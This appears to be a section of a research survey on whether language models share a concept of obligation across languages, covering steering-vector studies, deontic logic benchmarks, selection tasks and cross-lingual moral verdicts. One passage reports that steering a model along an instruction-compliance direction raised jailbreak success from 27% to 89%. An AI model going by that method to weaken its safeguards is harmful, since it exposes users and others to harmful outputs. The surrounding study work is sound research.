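A researcher might build an obligation vector by subtracting the average hidden state for plain descriptions ("Visitors usually sign in") from the average for duties ("Visitors must sign in"). This vector may mostly represent the fact that a rule is under discussion, which is equally true of "Visitors may sign in". To check, the researcher could build a permission vector in the same way, from the same descriptions, and steer with each vector in turn. The researcher would then ask, as in the direct test, whether a visitor who did not sign in broke a rule and whether the visitor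 was free not to sign in. If the obligation vector is specific to obligation, it should move the first answer towards "yes" and the second towards "no" more than the permission vector does. Asking whether the visitor was allowed to sign in would not help, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

Comparing languages makes the problem worse. If the English and Turkish obligation vectors had the same shared part, but their distinguishing parts were orthogonal and made up 5% of the squared length in each language, the cosine between the two vectors would be 0.95. Even if the distinguishing parts pointed in opposite directions, it would be 0.90. Two languages could therefore have almost the same obligation vector even if the parts that distinguish obligation from permission had nothing in common.

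To isolate what distinguishes duties from permissions, researchers can subtract a model's representations of permissions from those of matched duties in each language, then compare the results across languages. The subtraction removes what the two have in common, but the remaining difference is small and more vulnerable to sampling error, so researchers would need many sentences to estimate it well.

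### Chinese social values in six languages

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the largest multilingual steering study of values. They built C-Voices, a collection of 86,400 dilemmas, with 14,400 each in Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The dilemmas concern twelve values that the Chinese government promotes as "core socialist values", including patriotism, harmony, justice and the rule of law.

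The researchers took topics from reports in *People's Daily* and had a language model write the dilemmas in Chinese. Each has an option A that upholds the value and an option B that sacrifices it to a competing consideration. For the rule of law, these considerations include personal advancement and putting power above the rules; for justice, they include nepotism and trading money for power. Two annotators had to approve each dilemma, and a speaker of each target language proofread the translations.

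For each value, Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the options aligned with it and subtracted the average for the options conflicting with it. They scaled the result to length 1 and added it in the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. They measured the effect in two ways. The support rate is the probability that the model chooses option A over option B. The Likert score is the model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how closely option A resembles what it would choose, converted to a percentage.

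The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model.

| Language | Rule of law, unsteered | Change | Justice, unsteered | Change | Average change, all twelve values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66.9 | +15.6 | 70.1 | +10.1 | +5.6 |
| English | 64.6 | +8.5 | 70.7 | +10.6 | +7.3 |
| Japanese | 64.4 | +29.2 | 69.4 | +8.2 | +9.3 |
| Russian | 63.2 | +21.7 | 69.2 | +9.0 | +7.9 |

The paper labels these figures as Likert scores, but they are almost certainly support rates. The average gains match the range the text gives for support rates, 5.57 to 9.29 points. The unsteered averages here are also all about 62, while the Likert scores reported elsewhere for the same model start at 89 to 94.

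These figures come from the main experiment and do not measure transfer. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues applied the vectors derived from Chinese to five other languages, and the Likert score improved in all of them. They cautiously interpret this as a sign that the languages partly share their representations of values.

The rule of law is the value closest to duty, because its definition in C-Voices includes compliance with the law. But someone who upholds the law in these dilemmas is usually also honest, unselfish and respectable. A vector that only made the model prefer the more respectable option would therefore raise the scores for the rule of law, justice and integrity. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to steer the model on rule-of-law dilemmas with a different vector, such as the one for friendliness. They report no such comparison. The three methods they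 compared with their own were all ways of steering towards the same value.

In English, Japanese and Russian, the four largest gains were for the rule of law, integrity, equality and justice, and in Chinese these were four of the top five. Gains for prosperity and freedom were much smaller, and in Chinese the freedom vector had practically no effect (−0.2). The dilemmas may help explain the difference. For the four values with large gains, the option that conflicts with the value often involves cheating, favouritism or discrimination. In freedom dilemmas, the option aligned with the value can be much less clearly admirable. In one, a county governor approves holiday resorts that threaten wildlife, in the name of local governments' freedom to choose their own path.

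One would expect this pattern if the vectors mostly moved the model towards upright behaviour. It would also fit a narrower tendency to avoid breaking rules, which would be closer to a concept of prohibition. The data do not separate these two explanations, and some values may have clearer dilemmas than others.

The test format is also a concern because option A is the aligned one, so a vector that made the model more likely to answer "A" would raise the support rate in every language. A preference for "A" cannot explain the higher Likert scores, since the model rates a single option there, but steering could have raised those scores by making the model give higher ratings in general. Asking the model to rate option B as well would have tested this second possibility.

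Results on open questions avoid both problems. On selected items from FLAMES, a Chinese safety test, steering made the model's answers less harmful, with the largest improvement on questions about legality. In one example, a user asks how women working illegally in the sex trade avoid inspections. The unsteered model lists methods, while the steered one refuses and suggests reporting crimes to the police. Steering therefore changed more than the choice of a letter. But a general increase in caution would also produce this refusal, and the questions were all in Chinese.

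### English value vectors in four other languages

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from English to Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. Conformity is the closest of these to duty, and means holding back from acts that would upset others or violate social norms. The list also includes values that are not duties, such as power, achievement and hedonism.

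They gave models about 26,000 real questions from users and sorted the replies by whether they expressed a given value. The vector for that value was the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. They built "intrinsic" vectors from replies that the models gave without special instructions, and "prompted" vectors from replies influenced by an instruction to prioritise the value. They then steered the models as they answered Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people with various priorities and rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale.

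The table gives the average rise in points across the ten values for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. The last two rows show the effect of each vector after Han and colleagues removed its overlap with the other.

| Vector from English | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
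| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

The complete English vectors worked in all four other languages. They had a larger effect in Spanish than in English, but this may reflect different starting points and not necessarily a better fit, because steering has less effect on values that a model already endorses strongly. Comparing the English vectors with vectors built from Spanish or Korean replies would show how much of the possible effect transfers, but the researchers do not make this comparison.

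Transfer was less reliable in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrinsic vectors raised the average score in every language at moderate strength. At twice that strength, they still raised it in English, Spanish and French, but lowered it by 0.29 in Chinese and 0.59 in Korean. In the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, they raised the score by 0.80 in English but lowered it in all four other languages, by as much as 1.61 in Korean. The answer format may explain part of these declines, since the scores rose slightly in most of these cases when the models answered in their own words. A developer who tuned a duty vector on English alone could still choose a strength that lowers the score in Korean.

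A preference for virtuous answers probably does not explain the transfer in Qwen2.5-7B on its own. That preference should raise the score for benevolence but, if anything, lower it for power, and the averages include both. In an English test based on text adventure games, steering towards power increased power-seeking by 7% to 11%, whereas steering towards benevolence reduced it by about 3%. Han and colleagues also plotted the parts that the intrinsic and prompted vectors have in common, and found that related values lay close together, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The vectors therefore differ in ways that correspond to the values they are named after.

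A tendency to agree is harder to rule out. If steering made the model more likely to answer "very much like me" to any description, the average score would rise for all ten values in every language. Steering with the vector for power and checking whether the score for benevolence in Korean also rises would test this, much as the competing-target test does for ethical theories.

The prompted vectors contain a general component. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values, and the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. The average of these differences appears to represent compliance with instructions. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along it raised the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 27% to 89% on one standard test. This general component may explain why the prompted vectors kept their full effect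 in Korean after losing their overlap with the intrinsic ones.

In a study of obligation, the instruction-following component of a steering vector would be especially hard to separate from the concept itself, because an instruction is a kind of norm. A vector built by telling a model to "act as someone who takes duties seriously" could make it more obedient to its user without changing what it counts as a duty. It would be safer to build the vector from sentences that only describe other people's duties.

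### Duty or good behaviour?

The transfer experiments indicate that, in some models, a vector that changes the values a model expresses in one language has a similar effect in others, including languages as different as English and Korean. This is better evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe could provide. But the experiments concern what the model prefers or endorses, and a model can recognise a duty without preferring to fulfil it. A change in the probability of choosing the lawful option therefore does not show a change in the model's judgement of what the law requires.

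For C-Voices, a shared tendency to choose the upright option is the simpler explanation, because upright behaviour is common to most of the aligned options and duty under a rule is not. Dilemmas in which the rule and the kind act come apart would separate the two. Suppose that a patient arrives late at a clinic, and that a nurse could still see them:

| The clinic's rule | Option favoured by a vector for duty | Option favoured by a vector for good behaviour |
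|---|---|---|
| Staff must see late patients | see the patient | see the patient |
| Staff must not see late patients | turn the patient away | see the patient |
| Staff may see late patients or not | neither | see the patient |

Many of the dilemmas in C-Voices resemble the first row, where both vectors predict the same choice. In the second row they predict opposite choices, as long as the researchers tell the model that nobody's health is at risk, so that no other duty overrides the rule. The third row would show whether a vector treats every mention of a rule as a requirement.

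The researchers should also ask the model what the rule requires, separately from what the nurse should do. If a vector derived from Chinese made the model more likely to turn the patient away in Russian, but left its answer about the rule unchanged, the model would have a disposition to obey rules that is shared across the two languages. If the vector also led the model to describe the optional appointment in the third row as compulsory, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation of obligation.

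## What models say about duties in different languages

Steering experiments need access to a model's hidden states, but anyone can ask a model what a rule requires and compare its answers in different languages. These behavioural studies cost less and can include commercial models whose hidden states are private. Researchers have tested how models handle obligations in English and how models' moral verdicts vary between languages, but apparently nobody has tested how models' handling of obligations varies between languages.

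### Modal words as cues

*Deontological Keyword Bias* tested whether models from 2024 would classify 445 English descriptions of everyday acts as "deontic". None of the acts involved an obligation. Without a modal, six models classified at most 4% of the sentences as deontic. Adding *must*, *ought to*, *should* or *have to* raised the share to 98% for GPT-4o, 96% for GPT-4o mini, and between 54% and 89% for the other four. The paper's abstract reports a figure of over 90%, but only the two GPT-4o models exceeded that.

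People also respond to these words, though less strongly. The table gives average ratings from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). The first row covers sentences about real duties, such as a father keeping his children's emergency contacts up to date.

| Sentences | People, no modal | People, modal added | GPT-4o, no modal | GPT-4o, modal added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
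| Everyday acts | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

When there was no modal, people rated duties 1.21 points above everyday acts, compared with only 0.20 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings therefore depended almost entirely on the modal, and it missed most duties that lacked one.

The wording of the question may partly explain these errors. Linguists would class "I must water the plants" as deontic whether or not the speaker has a real duty. When asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini said yes to almost none of the everyday acts, even with a modal, though some other models still said yes. Showing the models two examples of each answer, with reasons, also lowered the average rate of false obligations from 88% to 28%, while they still recognised 95% of the real duties. Most of the models could evidently tell a duty from a strongly worded remark when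 the question was clear.

The paper's figures don't really support its suggestion that stronger modals had larger effects. *Ought to*, which is usually weaker than *have to*, led models to answer yes for 83% of the everyday acts, compared with 64% for *have to*. The study used only English, so it is unknown whether the Turkish suffix *-meli* has a similar effect.

### How often models use words of obligation

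Models rely heavily on words like *must* and *should* when interpreting text, but use them less often than people do when writing. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted *must*, *should*, *ought to*, *need to* and forms of *have to* in English replies to requests for advice and to posts asking who was in the wrong. People used them 47.9 times per 10,000 words in replies to requests for advice and 51.0 times in replies about who was in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, used them between 13.0 and 33.5 times. The comparison left out replies of under 50 words, which excluded nearly half of the human replies and almost none of the models'.

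The difference seems to be mainly stylistic. In collections of news-style narratives and answers to questions, models used *have to* much less than people did (1.7 times per 10,000 words against 5.3) but used *must* slightly more (3.4 against 2.5). Hart and colleagues attribute this to the formal prose in models' training data. A model that writes "It is essential to call her today" expresses much the same demand as a person who writes "You have to call her today", but the count includes only the second sentence. It also includes inferences such as "You must be tired", which don't express duties.

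Comparing such counts between languages would be even harder, because languages differ in how often they use modals to impose duties. A low count in one language would therefore be weak evidence of how a model represents obligation in that language.

### Reasoning from one norm to another

Tests of reasoning come closer to the concept of duty, because a duty is partly defined by what follows from it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested five models from 2024 on 640 short inferences about norms. In a typical problem, the model must decide whether "It is permitted to answer" follows from "It is obligatory to answer". Another 480 inferences had the same forms but concerned knowledge, with "certain" in place of "obligatory" and "possible" in place of "permitted".

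GPT-4o, the best of the five, got 84.2% of the inferences about norms right without examples and 97.0% after seeing one example of each pattern. The table shows how often it accepted four patterns that are valid in standard deontic logic when given no examples. Each figure is based on 60 problems.

| Inference | Norms | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory, so permitted | 56.7% | 91.7% |
| not permitted, so not obligatory | 100% | 75.0% |
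| not obligatory, so permitted not to | 96.7% | 100% |
| not permitted, so obligatory not to | 71.7% | 86.7% |

The first two inferences are logically equivalent, yet GPT-4o always accepted one and rejected the other almost half the time when they concerned norms. One explanation is the phrase "can choose to", which suggests that the act is optional. It is one of five expressions the dataset uses for permission, so if the five were equally common, it would account for at most 20 points of the 43-point gap. "You are permitted to answer" can also suggest that answering is optional, though less strongly. But "it is possible" also suggests that something is less than certain, and GPT-4o still nearly always accepted the step from certain to possible. The model may have handled norms and evidence differently, much as the hidden states of some older models separate the two senses of *must*.

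Rejecting the first inference isn't always a mistake either. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) points out that the step from "necessary" to "possible" is valid only if every world has access to at least one world. For norms, this condition is the traditional assumption that obligations never conflict.

The last inference matters most for comparing languages, because it links the logical form of German *darfst nicht* to that of English *must not*. A model that treated the two forms as equivalent should accept the step from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to". GPT-4o accepted it 71.7% of the time, but only 31.7% when told to reason step by step. The wording may have contributed to the rejections, since "It is mandatory not to litter" is an unusual way to state a prohibition.

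The content of the problems also affected GPT-4o's score, which was 94% when the content fitted common sense and 72% when it conflicted, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Scores could therefore differ between languages even if the model reasoned about norms the same way in each, because a statement that conflicts with common opinion in English text may not do so in Hindi text. The study used only English problems, so it could not test this.

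Some newer benchmarks are broader or harder. *ModalBench* covers five systems of modal logic, including a deontic one. Three models scored between 73% and 91% on it when they reasoned step by step. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks built from US rules. In April 2026, the best score on a hard set of its numerical problems was 44.4%. Low scores on such tasks may reflect long documents and difficult calculations more than a poor grasp of obligation.

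### Checking whether someone broke a rule

In one version of the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny. Four cards each have the weather on one side and the guard's behaviour on the other, and the visible sides read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving". To check whether the guard followed the rule, one needs to turn over "sunny" and "guard leaving", because only these could reveal a violation. Fewer than 10% of people solve the original version, which concerns letters and numbers, but people do much better when the rule is a social one.

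*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 80 problems with duties or prohibitions and 80 with descriptive rules about arbitrary pairings, such as prime numbers and lower-case letters. Every model did better on the problems about norms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all of these and 70% of the others. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, solved 17.5% of the problems about norms and 12.5% of the others.

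This advantage may not come from the norms themselves. Guards and doors are more familiar than prime numbers on cards, so the two sets differ in content as well as modality. A better comparison would keep the guard and replace "must unlock the door" with "always unlocks the door".

The most common error was to choose cards that repeated the words of the rule. In the guard problem, for example, Llama 3.3 70B chose "guard unlocking the door". For a prohibition, however, matching the words gives the right answer. If a visitor must not enter while a lamp is on, the card "visitor entering" repeats the rule and could also reveal a violation. Llama 3.3 70B chose the card that could reveal a violation in every problem about a prohibition, but in only 47.5% of those about a duty. Because matching words could produce this difference, it doesn't show that the model understood prohibition better than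 duty.

Abe and colleagues left out permissions because nothing can violate them. For the rule "Visitors may enter while the lamp is on," the correct answer is to turn over no cards. Permission items would still be useful, because a model that treated every rule as a requirement would choose some cards anyway. The published examples are all in English, but the task would translate well. The correct cards depend on the rule, not on local opinion, so one answer key would work for every language.

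### Moral verdicts in six languages

Researchers who compare languages mostly ask models for moral verdicts. Farid and colleagues came closest to studying permission. They asked 13 models whether actions were permissible, with questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

The models usually matched the reference answers best in English. They also did so on UniMoral, a set of dilemmas for which speakers of each language supplied the answers, so translation cannot explain the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.75 for English, 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. On a set of Chinese dilemmas, however, the models did best in Russian, with 0.51.

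A model can score low without applying a different morality. On an evenly split two-way choice, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 by this measure. The Hindi score is close to that, so some models may have fallen back on a default answer.

The evidence that the models' reasoning was more alike than their verdicts comes from one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Farid and colleagues had another model rate how much Qwen's explanations used each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism was the most prominent in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. An expert checked 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi, and largely agreed with the ratings.

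But this agreement is coarse, because two explanations can both involve weighing consequences and still differ on who has a duty to do what. A model's explanation also may not accurately describe the process that produced its verdict, so similar explanations are weak evidence of similar internal states.

### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

When a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, the cause could be how it processes the dilemma or how it reasons afterwards. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Each dilemma appeared in both languages, and the models reasoned about each version once in English and once in Chinese.

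Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model finds the narrator in the wrong, with s the language of the story and r the language of the reasoning. The effect of each language is the average size of the change when the other stays fixed:

effect of reasoning language = ½ × [|Y(EN, ZH) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(ZH, ZH) − Y(ZH, EN)|]

effect of story language = ½ × [|Y(ZH, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(ZH, ZH) − Y(EN, ZH)|]

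On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the percentage by an average of 7.2 points, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the average shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Li and colleagues say the reasoning language accounts for about twice the variance, but these figures are average shifts, not statistical variances.

Changing the reasoning language, however, reversed about as many individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas as changing the story language did, and on the Chinese dilemmas it reversed clearly fewer in four of the nine models. The number of reversals and the shift in the percentage can differ because opposite reversals cancel out in the percentage. If a change reverses 20 of 100 verdicts, the percentage shifts by 8 points when 14 become more lenient and 6 harsher, but by only 4 when the split is 12 to 8. The reasoning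 language therefore seems to push verdicts more consistently in one direction, without necessarily affecting more of them.

The shift was mostly towards leniency in Chinese. Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model's verdicts depended on seven moral considerations, including care, loyalty and two kinds of authority. The order of importance stayed about the same across the four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The main difference was in how readily the models condemned anyone. This resembles the offset between languages that can mislead a probe. It is consistent with models sharing moral considerations across languages but having a different threshold for condemning someone in each, though the study did not examine hidden states.

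Other things changed along with the reasoning language. The instruction told models to be, for example, a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which assigns a persona as well as a language. Telling them to apply English moral standards while answering in Chinese reduced the effect by 12% to 33%, so the persona may explain part of it. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, and some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories. Finally, all the verdicts concerned bad behaviour in general rather than breaches of duty.

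### One concept, different beliefs

In one of these dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model's response in English condemned the parents, while its response in Chinese supported them. This difference could come from two concepts of duty, or equally from one concept and different beliefs about what the parents owed her.

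In Kratzer's account of modals, what is obligatory holds in every acceptable world. This is part of the concept of obligation, but the norms that determine which worlds are acceptable can vary. "The parents must help her" can therefore be true under one family's norms and false under another's with no change in the meaning of *must*.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gives the example of tax evasion. Most people regard tax evasion as plainly wrong where taxes pay for schools and hospitals, but many may regard it as a reasonable response where officials steal the revenue. A model trained on text from both kinds of society could learn each attitude from a different language.

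Powdthavee tested six models in nine languages. Verdicts differed more between languages when dilemmas hinted at unreliable institutions without saying so than when they concerned private matters such as deceiving a friend. But the main planned comparison, with dilemmas that described the institutional failure openly, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

To separate the concept from beliefs, a researcher can state the rule in the question. The answers below are invented:

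| Question | Danish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Must shopkeepers declare cash income? | yes | no |
| The law says that shopkeepers must declare cash income. Does one who hides it break the law? | yes | yes |
| Under that law, may a shopkeeper leave cash income out? | no | no |
| The law now says that shopkeepers need not declare cash income. Does one who leaves it out break the law? | no | no |

The model's answers differ between languages on the first question, where it has to supply the norms, but agree once the question specifies the law. This is what one concept and two sets of beliefs would produce. If the model answered "yes" to the third question in Bengali, it would be treating a legal requirement as optional, which would be evidence of a different concept or a poor grasp of Bengali. As in a steering experiment, the researcher should ask separately what the shopkeeper should do.

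### Why agreement proves little

Agreement between languages isn't good evidence of a shared concept either, since even Hämmerl and colleagues' separate models for each language agreed closely.

Agreement can also depend on which questions researchers ask. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared human moral ratings with those of GPT-4o mini. Someone who always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves received positive average ratings from both, 2.56 from people and 3.70 from the model. When the researchers changed the ending to "before buying food for their children", the human rating fell to −0.32, but the model's rose slightly to 3.81. The first item alone would have suggested that the model's ratings of how debtors ought to act were similar to people's. A model's answers in two languages could likewise agree on one item and diverge on a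 slightly different one.

Safety training could also produce agreement between languages. The prompts in Powdthavee's first study named the problem directly, such as an informal payment to an official. The models' verdicts on these dilemmas varied no more between languages than their verdicts on private matters. Powdthavee suggests that training may have taught the models a standard response to such wording in every language. If so, a model could condemn bribery in both Danish and Bengali without using a general concept of duty in either language.

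Even a genuine moral judgement may rely on components that are not specific to morality. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) located heads that contribute to moral verdicts in 14 models. In one test, removing these heads weakened moral and purely descriptive judgements by 30% each.

A model's answers give better evidence of a shared mechanism when researchers change something in one language and look for an effect in another. To study the bias towards modal words this way, they could fine-tune a model on English examples until it no longer took "I must water the plants" for a real duty, then test it on Turkish sentences with *-meli*. If the model also made fewer errors in Turkish, and fine-tuning on unrelated English examples had no such effect, the two languages would probably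 share some of the mechanism behind the bias. Researchers should also check that the model still recognises real duties in Turkish, since it might only have learned to answer "no" more often.
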